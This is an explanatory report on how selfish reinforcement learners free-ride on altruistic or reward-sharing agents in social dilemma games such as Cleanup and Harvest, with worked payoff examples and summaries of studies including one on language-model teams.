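# Free-riding by selfish learners on prosocial and reward-sharing agents

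## Social dilemmas, selfish learners and prosocial rewards

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by holding back effort or taking more than its share, but everyone would be better off if nobody did so. Examples include maintaining a shared irrigation system and fishing in shared waters. Economists, biologists and political scientists have long studied how people get out of such situations. Since about 2017, some machine learning researchers have studied them using software agents that learn from experience, both to model human cooperation and to build agents that can handle a mix of shared and conflicting interests.

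Selfish learners, which use reinforcement learning to maximise only their own reward, usually do badly as a group in social dilemma experiments. A common remedy is to train prosocial agents, whose objective includes the rewards of others or the fairness of the outcome, for example through a penalty for unequal outcomes. Prosocial agents often cooperate well with one another, but a cooperative group also gives its members an opportunity to free-ride, which means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. This report examines what happens to such a group when some of its members are selfish learners.

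### Several learners in one world

In reinforcement learning an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions (or into probabilities of actions), and learning means changing the policy so as to collect more reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted a little. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

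Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the difference between the agent's new estimate of its return and its previous one. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when better returns follow them. Neither method refers to other agents. Both produce a selfish learner if r is the agent's own reward, and a prosocial one if the designer mixes other agents' rewards into r.

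The simplest way to train several agents is to give each its own copy of the algorithm and put them all in the same world. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, did this with pairs of agents and called the learners independent, because each treats the other as part of the environment. An agent experiences its co-player's learning only as a slow change in how the world responds to its actions. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that the environment therefore keeps changing, so learning may not converge. They also note that such a "naive" learner ignores how its own conduct changes what its co-players learn. If an agent stops contributing, the others may find that contributing is no longer worthwhile and stop too. The agent's reward then falls, but its update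 rule does not connect the fall to its earlier effect on the others' incentives.

### When a game is a social dilemma

Game theorists usually begin with two players who each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Each player receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S. The game is a social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, if 2R exceeds T + S (so that steady cooperation is better than taking turns at exploiting each other), and if players have at least one of two temptations to defect, called greed and fear. Greed is present when T exceeds R, so that a player gains more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with it. Fear is present when P exceeds S, so that a player facing a defector does better by also defecting than by being exploited.

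Three classic games differ in whether they involve greed, fear or both. In the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0) has greed without fear, Stag Hunt (4, 0, 3, 1) has fear without greed, and the Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 0, 4, 1) has both. A reliable assurance that the others will cooperate removes fear but not greed.

Real dilemmas rarely offer a single choice between two options, because cooperation takes many actions over time, comes in degrees, and relies on partial information. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined a *sequential social dilemma* as a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, whose long-run returns satisfy the inequalities above. A Markov game is a world whose state changes with the players' joint actions. The experimenter estimates the returns by fixing the policies, simulating many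 episodes and averaging the results.

In Gathering, one of the two worlds they built, two agents collect apples, and either can remove the other for a while by hitting it twice with a beam. Firing the beam earns no reward, but selfish learners came to fire it often when apples were scarce or when a hit kept the rival away for long. Gathering and the second world, a hunting game called Wolfpack, both reduced to a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the same change in the set-up promoted cooperation in one and discouraged it in the other. So the payoffs alone do not determine what learners will do. As Du and colleagues stress, an agent has to learn a whole policy to carry out its choice, and how it learns that policy affects the outcome.

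Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to N players. Write R_c(ℓ) for the average return of the cooperators and R_d(ℓ) for that of the defectors when ℓ players cooperate. The game is a dilemma if three conditions hold:

1. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: R_c(N) > R_d(0).
2. Mutual cooperation beats being exploited by defectors: R_c(N) > R_c(0).
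3. Fear, greed or both are present. Fear means R_d(i) > R_c(i) for small enough i, and greed means the same inequality for large enough i.

The 0 in R_c(0) must count the *other* players who cooperate, because a group without cooperators has no cooperators' return to average. The i in the third condition also counts the other cooperators, and the paper's two-player examples make sense only on this reading.

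These conditions also allow games in which the group does best when a few members defect. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, exclude such games by requiring that each player's cooperation raise the group's total reward whatever the others do. They call a dilemma strict if each player also always gets a higher reward by defecting.

### A public goods game with five players

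A small game lets us compare the defences against free-riding using the same numbers. Five players each decide whether to contribute. Contributing takes 1 from the contributor's reward and adds 0.6 to every player's, including the contributor's. The contributor therefore loses 0.4 overall, and the other four gain 2.4 between them. Each player earns 2 if all five contribute and 0 if nobody does.

| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
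|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Payoff from not contributing | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

All the conditions hold. Mutual contribution (2) beats both mutual refusal (0) and contributing alone (−0.4). Fear is present because 0 exceeds −0.4, and greed is present because 2.4 exceeds 2. Each contribution always adds 2 to the group's total, so this is a strict dilemma as Willis and colleagues define it.

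Plotting the two rows as curves gives a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis shows how many other players cooperate, and the height of each curve shows what one more player earns by cooperating or defecting. The number of cooperators tends to fall where the defection curve is higher, because a player gains by defecting, and to rise where the cooperation curve is higher. In the five-player game, the curves are parallel lines with defection 0.4 above cooperation, so the number of contributors tends to fall to zero. Zero contributions is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a state in which no player gains by changing its choice alone.

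In Stag Hunt and Chicken, the curves cross. The cooperation curve in Stag Hunt is higher only at the right-hand end, so a group can settle at full cooperation or at none, depending on where it starts. In Chicken it is higher only at the left, and the group ends up with a mix of cooperators and defectors. A Schelling diagram also shows what Du and colleagues call the minimum viable coalition, the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than players in a group of defectors. Here it is two, since two contributors earn 0.2 each and a lone contributor loses 0.4.

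Two differences in the table are easy to confuse. A player who stops contributing gains 0.4, whatever the others do. But a free-rider earns 1 more than each contributor in its group. With four contributors and one free-rider, for example, the free-rider earns 2.4 and each contributor earns 1.4. A selfish learner can discover the 0.4 gain by trial and error because it results from the learner's own choice, while an observer who compares free-riders with contributors in the same group sees the difference of 1.

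### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the experimental work uses two grid worlds, Cleanup and Harvest (also called Commons Harvest). In Hughes and colleagues' versions, five agents move around a two-dimensional map, each with a limited view of its surroundings. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

Cleanup is a public goods problem. Apples grow in a field, and waste collects in a river some distance away. New waste appears with probability 0.5 at each time step until it covers 40 per cent of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste accumulates and stop growing at saturation. (The paper's supplement gives an apple growth rate that rises with the waste, which contradicts the main text and appears to be an error.) Each episode begins with a saturated river, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and while an agent is away cleaning, those that stayed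 in the field can eat the apples.

In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples on the ground rather than by doing a chore, because the chance that an eaten apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares. The chance per step is 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none, so a stripped patch never recovers. If the number of nearby apples doesn't change, an eaten apple takes 20 steps on average to grow back when it has three or more neighbours and 200 when it has one, in an episode of 1,000 steps.

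Hughes and colleagues call both dilemmas *intertemporal* because defection is the best policy over a short horizon and the damage comes later. This also makes learning harder, because an agent gets the reward for taking an apple immediately, while the harm appears much later, mixed with the effects of the other agents' actions.

Agents in both worlds can also fire a fining beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent that fires it and 50 from the target's, while a miss subtracts nothing. No one receives the fine, so each hit lowers the total reward by 51, as much as 51 apples provide.

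One cooperator can achieve more in Cleanup than in Harvest, because a cleaner produces something for the group, whereas others can eat the apples that an abstainer leaves. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found this contrast in *OpenSocialJax*, where large language models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, played versions of both games with hidden rules. In mixed teams of five models, one cooperative agent could sustain the public good in the Cleanup variant by giving up some of its own return, but could not prevent the apples from running out in the Harvest variant.

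How much a single cleaner can achieve also depends on the implementation. In the seven-player Cleanup from Melting Pot, a widely used collection of test worlds, pollution grows faster than one agent can clean it. In the Cleanup of *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), using the cleaning beam reduces an agent's reward by 1, and a fined agent also leaves the game for 25 steps. Scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the worlds have the same name.

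Nobody can work out the Schelling diagram of such a world by hand, so researchers measure it. Hughes and colleagues did this by forcing some agents to cooperate and others to free-ride. In Harvest, they stopped the cooperators from picking apples in thinly stocked areas. In Cleanup, they removed the free-riders' ability to clean and gave the remaining agents a small group reward. Both worlds met the criteria for a social dilemma.

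Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, used trained policies instead. They trained defectors on purely individual rewards and cooperators on partly shared rewards, then tested every mixture of the two in the seven-player worlds. In Harvest, an agent earned a higher reward by defecting, however many of the others cooperated. In Cleanup, the group's total reward jumped when the number of cooperators rose from one to two, because pollution falls only if at least two agents clean at once. Defectors also did some cleaning, but cooperators started at a lower level of pollution. Externality Mushrooms seemed from its rules to be a social dilemma but turned out not to be one, since the group's total reward was highest with one defector. The measured rewards therefore depend on the policies the experimenter picked as well as on the world,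 and a defector that cannot clean free-rides more heavily than one that cleans late.

### Prosocial objectives

The most direct way to make an agent prosocial is an *altruism weight*, w. The agent maximises

(1 − w) × its own reward + w × the mean reward of its co-players.

In the five-player game, contributing changes the agent's own reward by −0.4 and the mean reward of the other four by +0.6. With weight w on the others' mean, the agent's objective changes by −0.4(1 − w) + 0.6w, which equals w − 0.4. Whatever the others do, the agent does better by contributing if w is above 0.4 and by refusing if it is below. Several models of altruism put the weight on the mean of the whole group, including the agent, so their published weights are not directly comparable with w. With five players, a weight of 0.5 in that form is equivalent to w = 0.4.

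A *shared team reward* gives every agent the sum, or the mean, of all rewards. With n agents this corresponds to w = 1 − 1/n, or 0.8 in a group of five, so the agent's own reward counts as much as anyone else's. This removes the incentive to free-ride but makes learning harder, because an agent cannot tell from the team's reward how much it contributed, and an agent that idles while its team-mates work still collects a good reward. Du and colleagues describe this as the lazy agent problem.

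*Reward exchange* is an arrangement in which each agent keeps a fixed proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. After the exchange an agent holds

s × its own reward + (1 − s) × the mean reward of its co-players,

which is the altruism formula with w = 1 − s. At s = 1/n it becomes the team reward. The largest s that still resolves the dilemma is the game's self-interest level.

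An agent with *inequity aversion* receives its own reward minus two penalties based on the differences between its reward and others'. Researchers label the penalty for earning more "guilt" and the penalty for earning less "envy". An agent with only the envy penalty gains nothing when others do well, and it can reduce the penalty by lowering the rewards of agents that earn more as well as by raising its own.

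A related scheme, *social value orientation*, penalises an agent when the ratio of others' rewards to its own departs from a target. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a fast test suite that includes Cleanup and Harvest, implements this scheme alongside individual reward, common reward and reward exchange, so experimenters can compare all four in the same environments.

### Caring about reward and handing it over

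An altruism weight and a reward exchange can give a learner the same objective. If everyone in a group adopts the same one of these, with w = 1 − s, the training signals are identical under either arrangement. The agents' behaviour then wouldn't show which one was in use, but the two arrangements differ when an agent stays out.

Caring about another agent's reward changes only the caring agent's objective. It transfers no reward and leaves the environment's rewards unchanged. A selfish learner therefore receives the same reward among altruists as among any other contributors, and it still gains 0.4 by not contributing. The altruists continue to count the free-rider's reward as a benefit.

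Under reward exchange, an agent that gives part of its reward to another loses that amount, and even a selfish recipient then has a stake in the giver's success. If an agent keeps all of its reward, the others have no reason of their own to increase it.

Willis and colleagues (2023) object that built-in altruism often leaves the source of the extra reward unexplained, and that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt it. This objection is strong when agents belong to different owners, but weaker when one designer trains the whole group and can simply write the preference into each agent's objective. Reward transfer, however, requires a common currency that all the players value equally and some way to bind them to the agreement, such as a legal contract or code that makes the payments automatically.

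### Measuring the outcome

*Collective return* is the sum of all agents' environment rewards, without added penalties or bonuses. Leaving these out matters for agents with guilt or envy, whose training reward can be low even when the group collects many apples. Some papers divide the sum by the number of agents or time steps, which changes the figures but not comparisons within one experiment. Reward transfers between agents cancel out in the sum, so they affect collective return only by changing what the agents do.

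*Equality* is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For N agents with returns R_1 to R_N, Hughes and colleagues compute it as

1 − (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all ordered pairs) / (2N × sum of all returns).

An equality of 1 means that all agents earn the same. In the five-player game, one free-rider among four contributors lowers collective return from 10 to 8 and equality from 1 to 0.9, although the free-rider earns about 70 per cent more than each contributor. With a single contributor, who makes a loss, equality is still 0.6. The measure responds rather weakly to exploitation. It is also 1 when all agents are equally poor, and it is meaningless when total returns are zero or negative, which a few fines of 50 can cause.

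Experimenters also use measures specific to particular environments, such as the amount of waste cleaned in Cleanup, or the average time at which agents collect their rewards in Harvest, where an early average suggests that the apples ran out. The most informative measures of free-riding are the *returns by type of agent*, which average the returns of prosocial and selfish agents separately. A collective return of 8 in the five-player game could come from four contributors who receive 1.4 each and a free-rider who receives 2.4, or from five agents who receive 1.6 each after rewards are redistributed. When agents exchange reward, reports therefore need to state whether returns by type are measured before or after the transfer.

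## How a selfish learner comes to free-ride on altruists

### The selfish learner's gradient

Take one selfish learner in the five-player game. Let x be the probability that it contributes, and k the average number of its four co-players who contribute. Its expected reward is

0.6k − 0.4x.

Only the second term depends on what the learner does. Raising x lowers the reward at the same rate whether k is 0 or 4, so the gradient of the learner's own reward always points toward contributing less.

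A policy-gradient learner does not have this formula, so it must estimate the slope from the rewards it receives. It keeps a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. Under the simplest update rule, REINFORCE, the score for contributing changes by α × reward × (1 − x) after a round in which the learner contributes and by −α × reward × x after a round in which it refuses, where α is the learning rate. Suppose all four co-players contribute and x is 0.5. Contributing earns 2 and raises the score by 1.0α, while refusing earns 2.4 and lowers it by 1.2α. The two kinds of round are equally common, so the score falls by 0.1α per round on average, although half the individual updates raise it. Many implementations reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from the reward before updating. With a baseline of 2.2, both kinds of round lower the score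 by 0.1α.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, work out the average speed of this process for a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating always costs the same amount, as contributing does here:

dx/dt = 2α x²(1 − x)² × (return from cooperating − return from defecting)

In the five-player game the last bracket is −0.4. The squared factors make the probability change slowly when it is close to 0 or 1. Solving the equation gives about 17/α updates for a fall from 0.5 to 0.1, but about 135/α for a fall from 0.99 to 0.5. A selfish learner that starts as a copy of an altruist can therefore keep contributing for a long time, and a short experiment may miss the free-riding.

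### The altruist's gradient

An altruist uses the same update rule with a different reward. Its own loss of 0.4 and its co-players' mean gain of 0.6 combine, as before, to give a slope of w − 0.4, so it learns to contribute when w is above 0.4. In general, if a contribution costs 1 and returns m to every player, the slope is w − (1 − m) and the threshold is 1 − m. The number of players matters only through m. If a fixed benefit of 3 is split equally among the group, m is 0.6 with five players, 0.3 with ten and 0.03 with a hundred, so the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and then 0.97.

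An altruist just above the threshold learns slowly. At w = 0.5, its slope is 0.1, a quarter of the selfish learner's 0.4. By Russell and colleagues' equation, the altruist therefore needs four times as many updates to learn to contribute as the selfish learner needs to learn to stop. They learn at the same speed when w = 0.8, the weight that corresponds to a team reward.

Neither slope depends on how many others contribute. One selfish learner among four altruists therefore ends up refusing to contribute while the altruists end up contributing, and it earns 2.4 while each of them earns 1.4. Adding more selfish learners changes the payoffs but not the direction in which each agent learns.

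The altruists have no reason to react. If one of them withdrew, its own reward would rise from 1.4 to 1.8, but the mean reward of its co-players would fall from 1.65 to 1.05. With w = 0.5, its objective would drop from 1.525 to 1.425. Part of that drop comes from the free-rider's loss of 0.6, which the altruist's objective weights the same as any other co-player's loss.

### Why repeated play doesn't change this

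Altruists above the threshold contribute whether or not the selfish learner does. Because their contributions don't depend on reciprocity, refusing to contribute now does not reduce the learner's later rewards, and it has no long-run incentive to contribute.

Selfish learners often fail to find reciprocity even when it is available. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, by Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), reports an experiment in which policy-gradient learners played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could condition each move on the previous one. They cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperating the best choice whatever the other player did, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma. The infinitely repeated game has cooperative equilibria, but learners that maximise only their own reward rarely converge to them, as *Multi-agent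 cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) points out. Russell and colleagues prove that a population of such learners drifts to pure defection if partners always stay together or always switch at random.

In one exception, reported in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), selfish gradient learners in a population came to cooperate when their learning rates varied, although isolated pairs still ended in mutual defection. Those learners could adopt strategies resembling generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives some defections. Unconditional altruists never answer defection with defection, so a selfish learner that meets only them has no comparable reciprocity to learn from.

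### When altruists work harder

In the five-player game, an altruist's effort doesn't depend on the free-rider, because a contribution always adds 2 to the group's total. In most tasks, the value of a contribution isn't fixed. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) models mixed populations in which selfish agents choose whatever benefits them more and altruists choose whatever raises total welfare at the margin. If a free-rider's withdrawal makes the next unit of work more valuable, the altruists' best response is to work more.

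In Cleanup, when one agent leaves the river for the orchard, more waste can stay within reach of the remaining cleaners, so each cleaning action is more likely to remove some. One more agent is also eating apples, so fewer of the extra apples will go uneaten.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent gives up 10 apples of its own by cleaning, and that the first cleaner adds 100 apples to what the other four collect, the second 60 and the third 20. For an altruist with w = 0.5, becoming the second cleaner is worth 0.5 × 60/4 − 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, while becoming the third is worth −2.5. So among five altruists, two clean and three collect. Now replace one of the cleaners with a selfish learner that stays in the orchard. An altruist that was collecting now gains 2.5 by becoming the second cleaner. The river stays as clean as before, but the altruist gives up the 10 apples that the selfish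 learner keeps by not cleaning.

This depends on diminishing returns to cleaning. In the seven-player version of Cleanup, a single agent can't keep up with the pollution, so even an altruist may do better to collect apples than to clean alone. When one cleaner stops, another altruist can therefore start cleaning, or the last remaining cleaner can give up.

### Idle agents on a shared reward

Agents can free-ride without a selfish objective. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a single team reward and named the lazy agent problem. In one simple experiment, a central learner controlling both agents learned to use one while the other idled. Once the first agent had a useful policy, exploration by the second interfered with it and lowered the team's reward, so training discouraged the second agent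 from trying. Sunehag and colleagues compare this to a football team rewarded for goals, where the weaker scorer learns to stop shooting because its shots lead to worse results on average.

In a related problem, which Sunehag and colleagues call spurious rewards, a separate learner receives reward for things its team-mates did out of its sight. Du and colleagues add that the learner struggles to distinguish its team-mates' exploration from chance events in the environment.

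As a group grows, it gets harder to learn to contribute from a team reward and easier for a selfish learner to learn to free-ride. Suppose the other players in the five-player game still contribute at random, with probability one half. An agent's contribution adds 2 to the team's total, and the others' choices vary that total with a standard deviation of 2. With 101 players, if each contribution still adds 2 overall, the standard deviation is 10. A selfish learner in the five-player game gains 0.4 by refusing to contribute, against a standard deviation of 0.6 in its own reward. With 101 players, still sharing a benefit of 3 per contribution, it gains 0.97 against a standard deviation of only 0.15, so free-riding is much easier to learn than contributing from a team reward.

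Sunehag and colleagues reduced idleness by learning a separate value for each agent, with the values adding up to the team's. They also recommend letting agents share network weights, since agents with identical policies can't split into workers and idlers. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites later results on StarCraft benchmarks in which independent learners with shared parameters, using only the team reward, did as well as methods that estimate each agent's contribution. Agents in those benchmarks have no private rewards to compete for, however. In Cleanup, an apple rewards only the agent that eats it, so each agent's return depends on who works and who collects, even if all the agents have the same objective.

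### How altruists split into workers and collectors

The clearest example comes from McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. In their version of Social Value Orientation, an idea from social psychology, an agent's reward angle is

θ = arctan(mean reward of its co-players / its own reward),

and the agent maximises

own reward − κ × |target angle − θ|,

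where κ sets the strength of the preference. (McKee and colleagues write w for κ, but it isn't an altruism weight.) A target of 0° favours outcomes in which only the agent itself earns, 45° favours equal rewards, and 90° favours outcomes in which only the others earn. In the five-player game with one free-rider, the free-rider's angle is about 30° and each contributor's is about 50°.

Other papers, such as *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), use the same name for a weighted sum of one's own and others' rewards. An agent that puts positive weight on others in this sum benefits whenever they earn more, whereas under the angle it benefits only if the ratio moves towards its target.

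McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time for episodes of 1,000 steps. The agents played Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies once agents strip it. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four at each target angle of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, whose target angles came from normal distributions with means from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. The table shows average collective return and equality at the end of training for the uniform populations and for the mixed ones with a mean of 45° or more.

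| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

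The pure altruists at 90° collected the most in HarvestPatch, but their equality score was only 0.29. A population of 30 agents scores about that if nine split everything equally and the other 21 get nothing. McKee and colleagues found that most of the altruists worked for the group while a few specialised in taking the proceeds. Those few were free-riders by the definition used here, although they had the same objective as the workers.

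Part of the explanation is that somebody has to eat the apples. If every agent in Cleanup stayed in the river, nobody would earn anything, and an agent that aims at high rewards for others would fail completely. The objective also encourages a split, because agents can do well at either extreme. An agent that eats nothing while others eat is exactly on its 90° target and incurs no penalty. An agent that eats a lot is penalized, but the penalty can't exceed κ × 90°, whereas each apple still adds 1. McKee and colleagues' altruists were not altruists with w = 1, since their own apples kept full weight.

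Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) found a similar pattern with other prosocial objectives in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. They trained agents in Cleanup, Harvest and Escape Room, a game in which some agents must give up reward to pull a lever so that others can leave. The most productive set-ups often left one agent with almost nothing. When the researchers added a running record that discounted the gains of agents that had been ahead in earlier episodes, the agents in Escape Room shared the lever-pulling instead of leaving it to the same ones each time.

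In McKee and colleagues' Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned 1938.5, more than three times the pure altruists' 563.8, and shared it far more equally. This doesn't show that the variety of preferences caused the gain, because there was no uniform population at 75° to compare with. The only mean that appears in both groups is 45°, where the two earned 1.1 and 6.3 in Cleanup, both close to nothing. The benefit may come largely from moving the average target away from 90°, so that most agents were willing both to work and to eat. Within the mixed Cleanup populations, a wider spread of angles didn't significantly strengthen the effect of a higher mean.

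These populations also did not test whether selfish agents can invade. Their target angles varied around a mean, and in a population with a mean of 75°, a fully selfish agent at 0° would be more than six standard deviations away. All the agents also learned together from the start, so no selfish newcomer met an established group of altruists. A milder version of the same division of labour did appear in one mixed Cleanup population that McKee and colleagues examined closely. All its agents had fairly high target angles, but those with higher angles cleaned more and tended to see rewards go to others.

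### Stag Hunts, where one prosocial learner can help

Making a single agent prosocial sometimes helps that agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied games in which fear of cooperating alone is the obstacle to cooperation. Two players can each hunt a stag or forage. The payoff is h if both hunt, m if both forage, g for a player that hunts alone and c for one that forages while the other hunts, with h > c ≥ m > g. A selfish learner gains nothing by exploiting a hunter, since h exceeds c, but it risks getting g if it hunts and its partner doesn't.

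A player should therefore hunt if it puts the probability that its partner will hunt above some threshold p*. For a player with altruism weight w, this is

p* = [(m − g) − w(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

In the Stag Hunt from Leibo and colleagues (h = 4, g = 0, c = 3, m = 1), a player hunts if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is above p* = (1 − 3w)/2. For a selfish player (w = 0), this threshold is 50 per cent. It falls as w rises, because hunting alone still raises the partner's reward from 1 to 3, and it reaches zero at w = 1/3. Above that value of w, the prosocial player hunts regardless of what it expects its partner to do. Its selfish partner sees this, becomes more confident that it won't hunt alone and starts hunting too, so both earn 4.

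Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the idea with policy-gradient learners, comparing selfish agents with prosocial ones (w = 0.5). In the two-player matrix game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. In groups of five, the results depended on who played with whom. On a star network, where four agents each play only with a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt. When all five played with one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a "weak-link" game, where the lowest effort determines everyone's benefit, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

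They also tried games on a small grid. In their version of Harvest (not the game described earlier), an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait for it to mature, when picking it gave both players 2 points. Having one prosocial agent helped in this game, because random early play often produced mature plants and the partner easily learned to wait as well. It helped little in the grid version of the Stag Hunt. The stag moved towards the nearest agent, so even a prosocial agent tended to meet it alone during early exploration and learn to avoid it. A favourable payoff structure therefore isn't enough if agents rarely reach the cooperative outcome by chance while learning.

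These results don't carry over to games with greed, because the selfish learner's best response is to defect even when a prosocial agent makes its cooperation certain. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

With the payoffs from Leibo and colleagues for Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with w = 0.5 cooperates whatever its partner does. A selfish partner that learns the best response earns 4 in all three games, while the prosocial agent earns 4 in Stag Hunt, 1 in Chicken and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

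Cleanup meets the greed condition, which means that an agent earns more by defecting when its four co-players cooperate. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) draws this conclusion from the Schelling diagram that Hughes and colleagues measured. An altruist that reliably cleans the river therefore makes staying in the orchard more attractive to a selfish learner.

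## What prosocial agents and the whole group lose in mixed populations

When a selfish learner replaces an altruist in a group, it gains by free-riding, the remaining altruists lose the benefit of one contribution, and collective return falls. An average over all the agents combines these three changes. The table shows them separately for the five-player game, assuming that the altruists contribute unconditionally, as they do when w is above 0.4, and that the selfish agents have finished learning to free-ride.

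| Selfish agents in the group | Each altruist earns | Each selfish agent earns | Average per agent | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | – | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 5 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each time a selfish agent replaces an altruist, it earns 0.4 more than the altruist would have, and the other four agents lose 0.6 each, a combined loss six times the newcomer's gain. Free-riders also harm one another. A single free-rider earns 2.4, which is more than anyone earns in a group of five altruists, but two free-riders earn only 1.8 each. With two or more selfish agents, everyone is worse off than in an all-altruist group, although each selfish agent would still lose 0.4 by contributing.

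How much the altruists lose depends on what their earnings are compared with. Three altruists grouped with two free-riders earn 0.8 each, whereas they would earn 2 each if all five agents contributed and 0 if nobody did. Only a lone contributor, who earns −0.4, does worse than if nobody contributed. A designer who can keep selfish agents out should compare 0.8 with 2. If the two selfish agents can't be removed and the designer can only choose whether to make the other three altruistic, the designer should compare 0.8 with 0.

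An altruist's training reward can be positive even when its environment reward is negative. A lone contributor gets an environment reward of −0.4, but with w = 0.5 its training curve would show an objective of 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1, which is better than the 0 it would get by refusing to contribute.

### Free-riders in the grid worlds

Every contribution in the five-player game adds the same amount to the total. In the grid worlds, the effect of an action on the total varies, and a selfish agent can do great damage without gaining anything itself. For each of the nine SocialJax environments, Guo and colleagues took cooperators from groups trained on a common reward and defectors from groups trained on individual rewards. They mixed the trained policies in different proportions and averaged each type's returns over 30 episodes.

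In their version of Cleanup, as in the five-player game, a defector earned more than it would have by cooperating when there were plenty of cooperators. But apples grew only if the group contained at least three cooperators. With fewer, the cleaners' work produced no apples, so the free-riders had none to take.

In Harvest: Open, where all agents share one area, a single defector severely reduced the other agents' returns. Defectors typically ate the last apple in a patch. The cooperators had learned to leave more apples in each patch, so they tended to hold back even more when a defector was present. Yet an agent whose co-players all cooperated earned less by defecting than by cooperating too.

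Willis and colleagues found the opposite in their seven-player Harvest, where a player did better by defecting, however many of the others cooperated. The policies may explain the difference. Willis and colleagues trained their cooperators on partly shared rewards rather than a common one, and these cooperators may have left a different number of apples for a defector to take. The SocialJax defectors had also learned to harvest among other selfish agents, where a rival soon eats any apple an agent leaves. A selfish agent that kept learning among cooperators might discover that it does better with some restraint, but Guo and colleagues mixed the policies only after training had ended.

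The layout of a world can limit the damage defectors do. Harvest: Closed divides the apples between two rooms, and it took more than one defector to hurt the others badly there. A lone defector that had stripped one room of apples still had to find the entrance to the other.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only cooperative agent in the mixed team of language models from OpenSocialJax. In the Cleanup variant, it did a growing share of the cleaning over five trials, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. Guo and colleagues compared each model's return with its return in a team of five copies of itself. Claude's return was far lower in the mixed team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

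In the Harvest variant, Claude's return fell to the level of the other models, and the orchard ran out as early as in those models' own single-model teams. Claude noted that the apples it left mostly went to others, and it stopped leaving them to regrow. The free-riders gained only slightly because there was little left to take. These results come from three random seeds. Each model saw only its own score, so "cooperative" describes Claude's behavior rather than a prosocial reward.

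### Nine kinds of reward in one population

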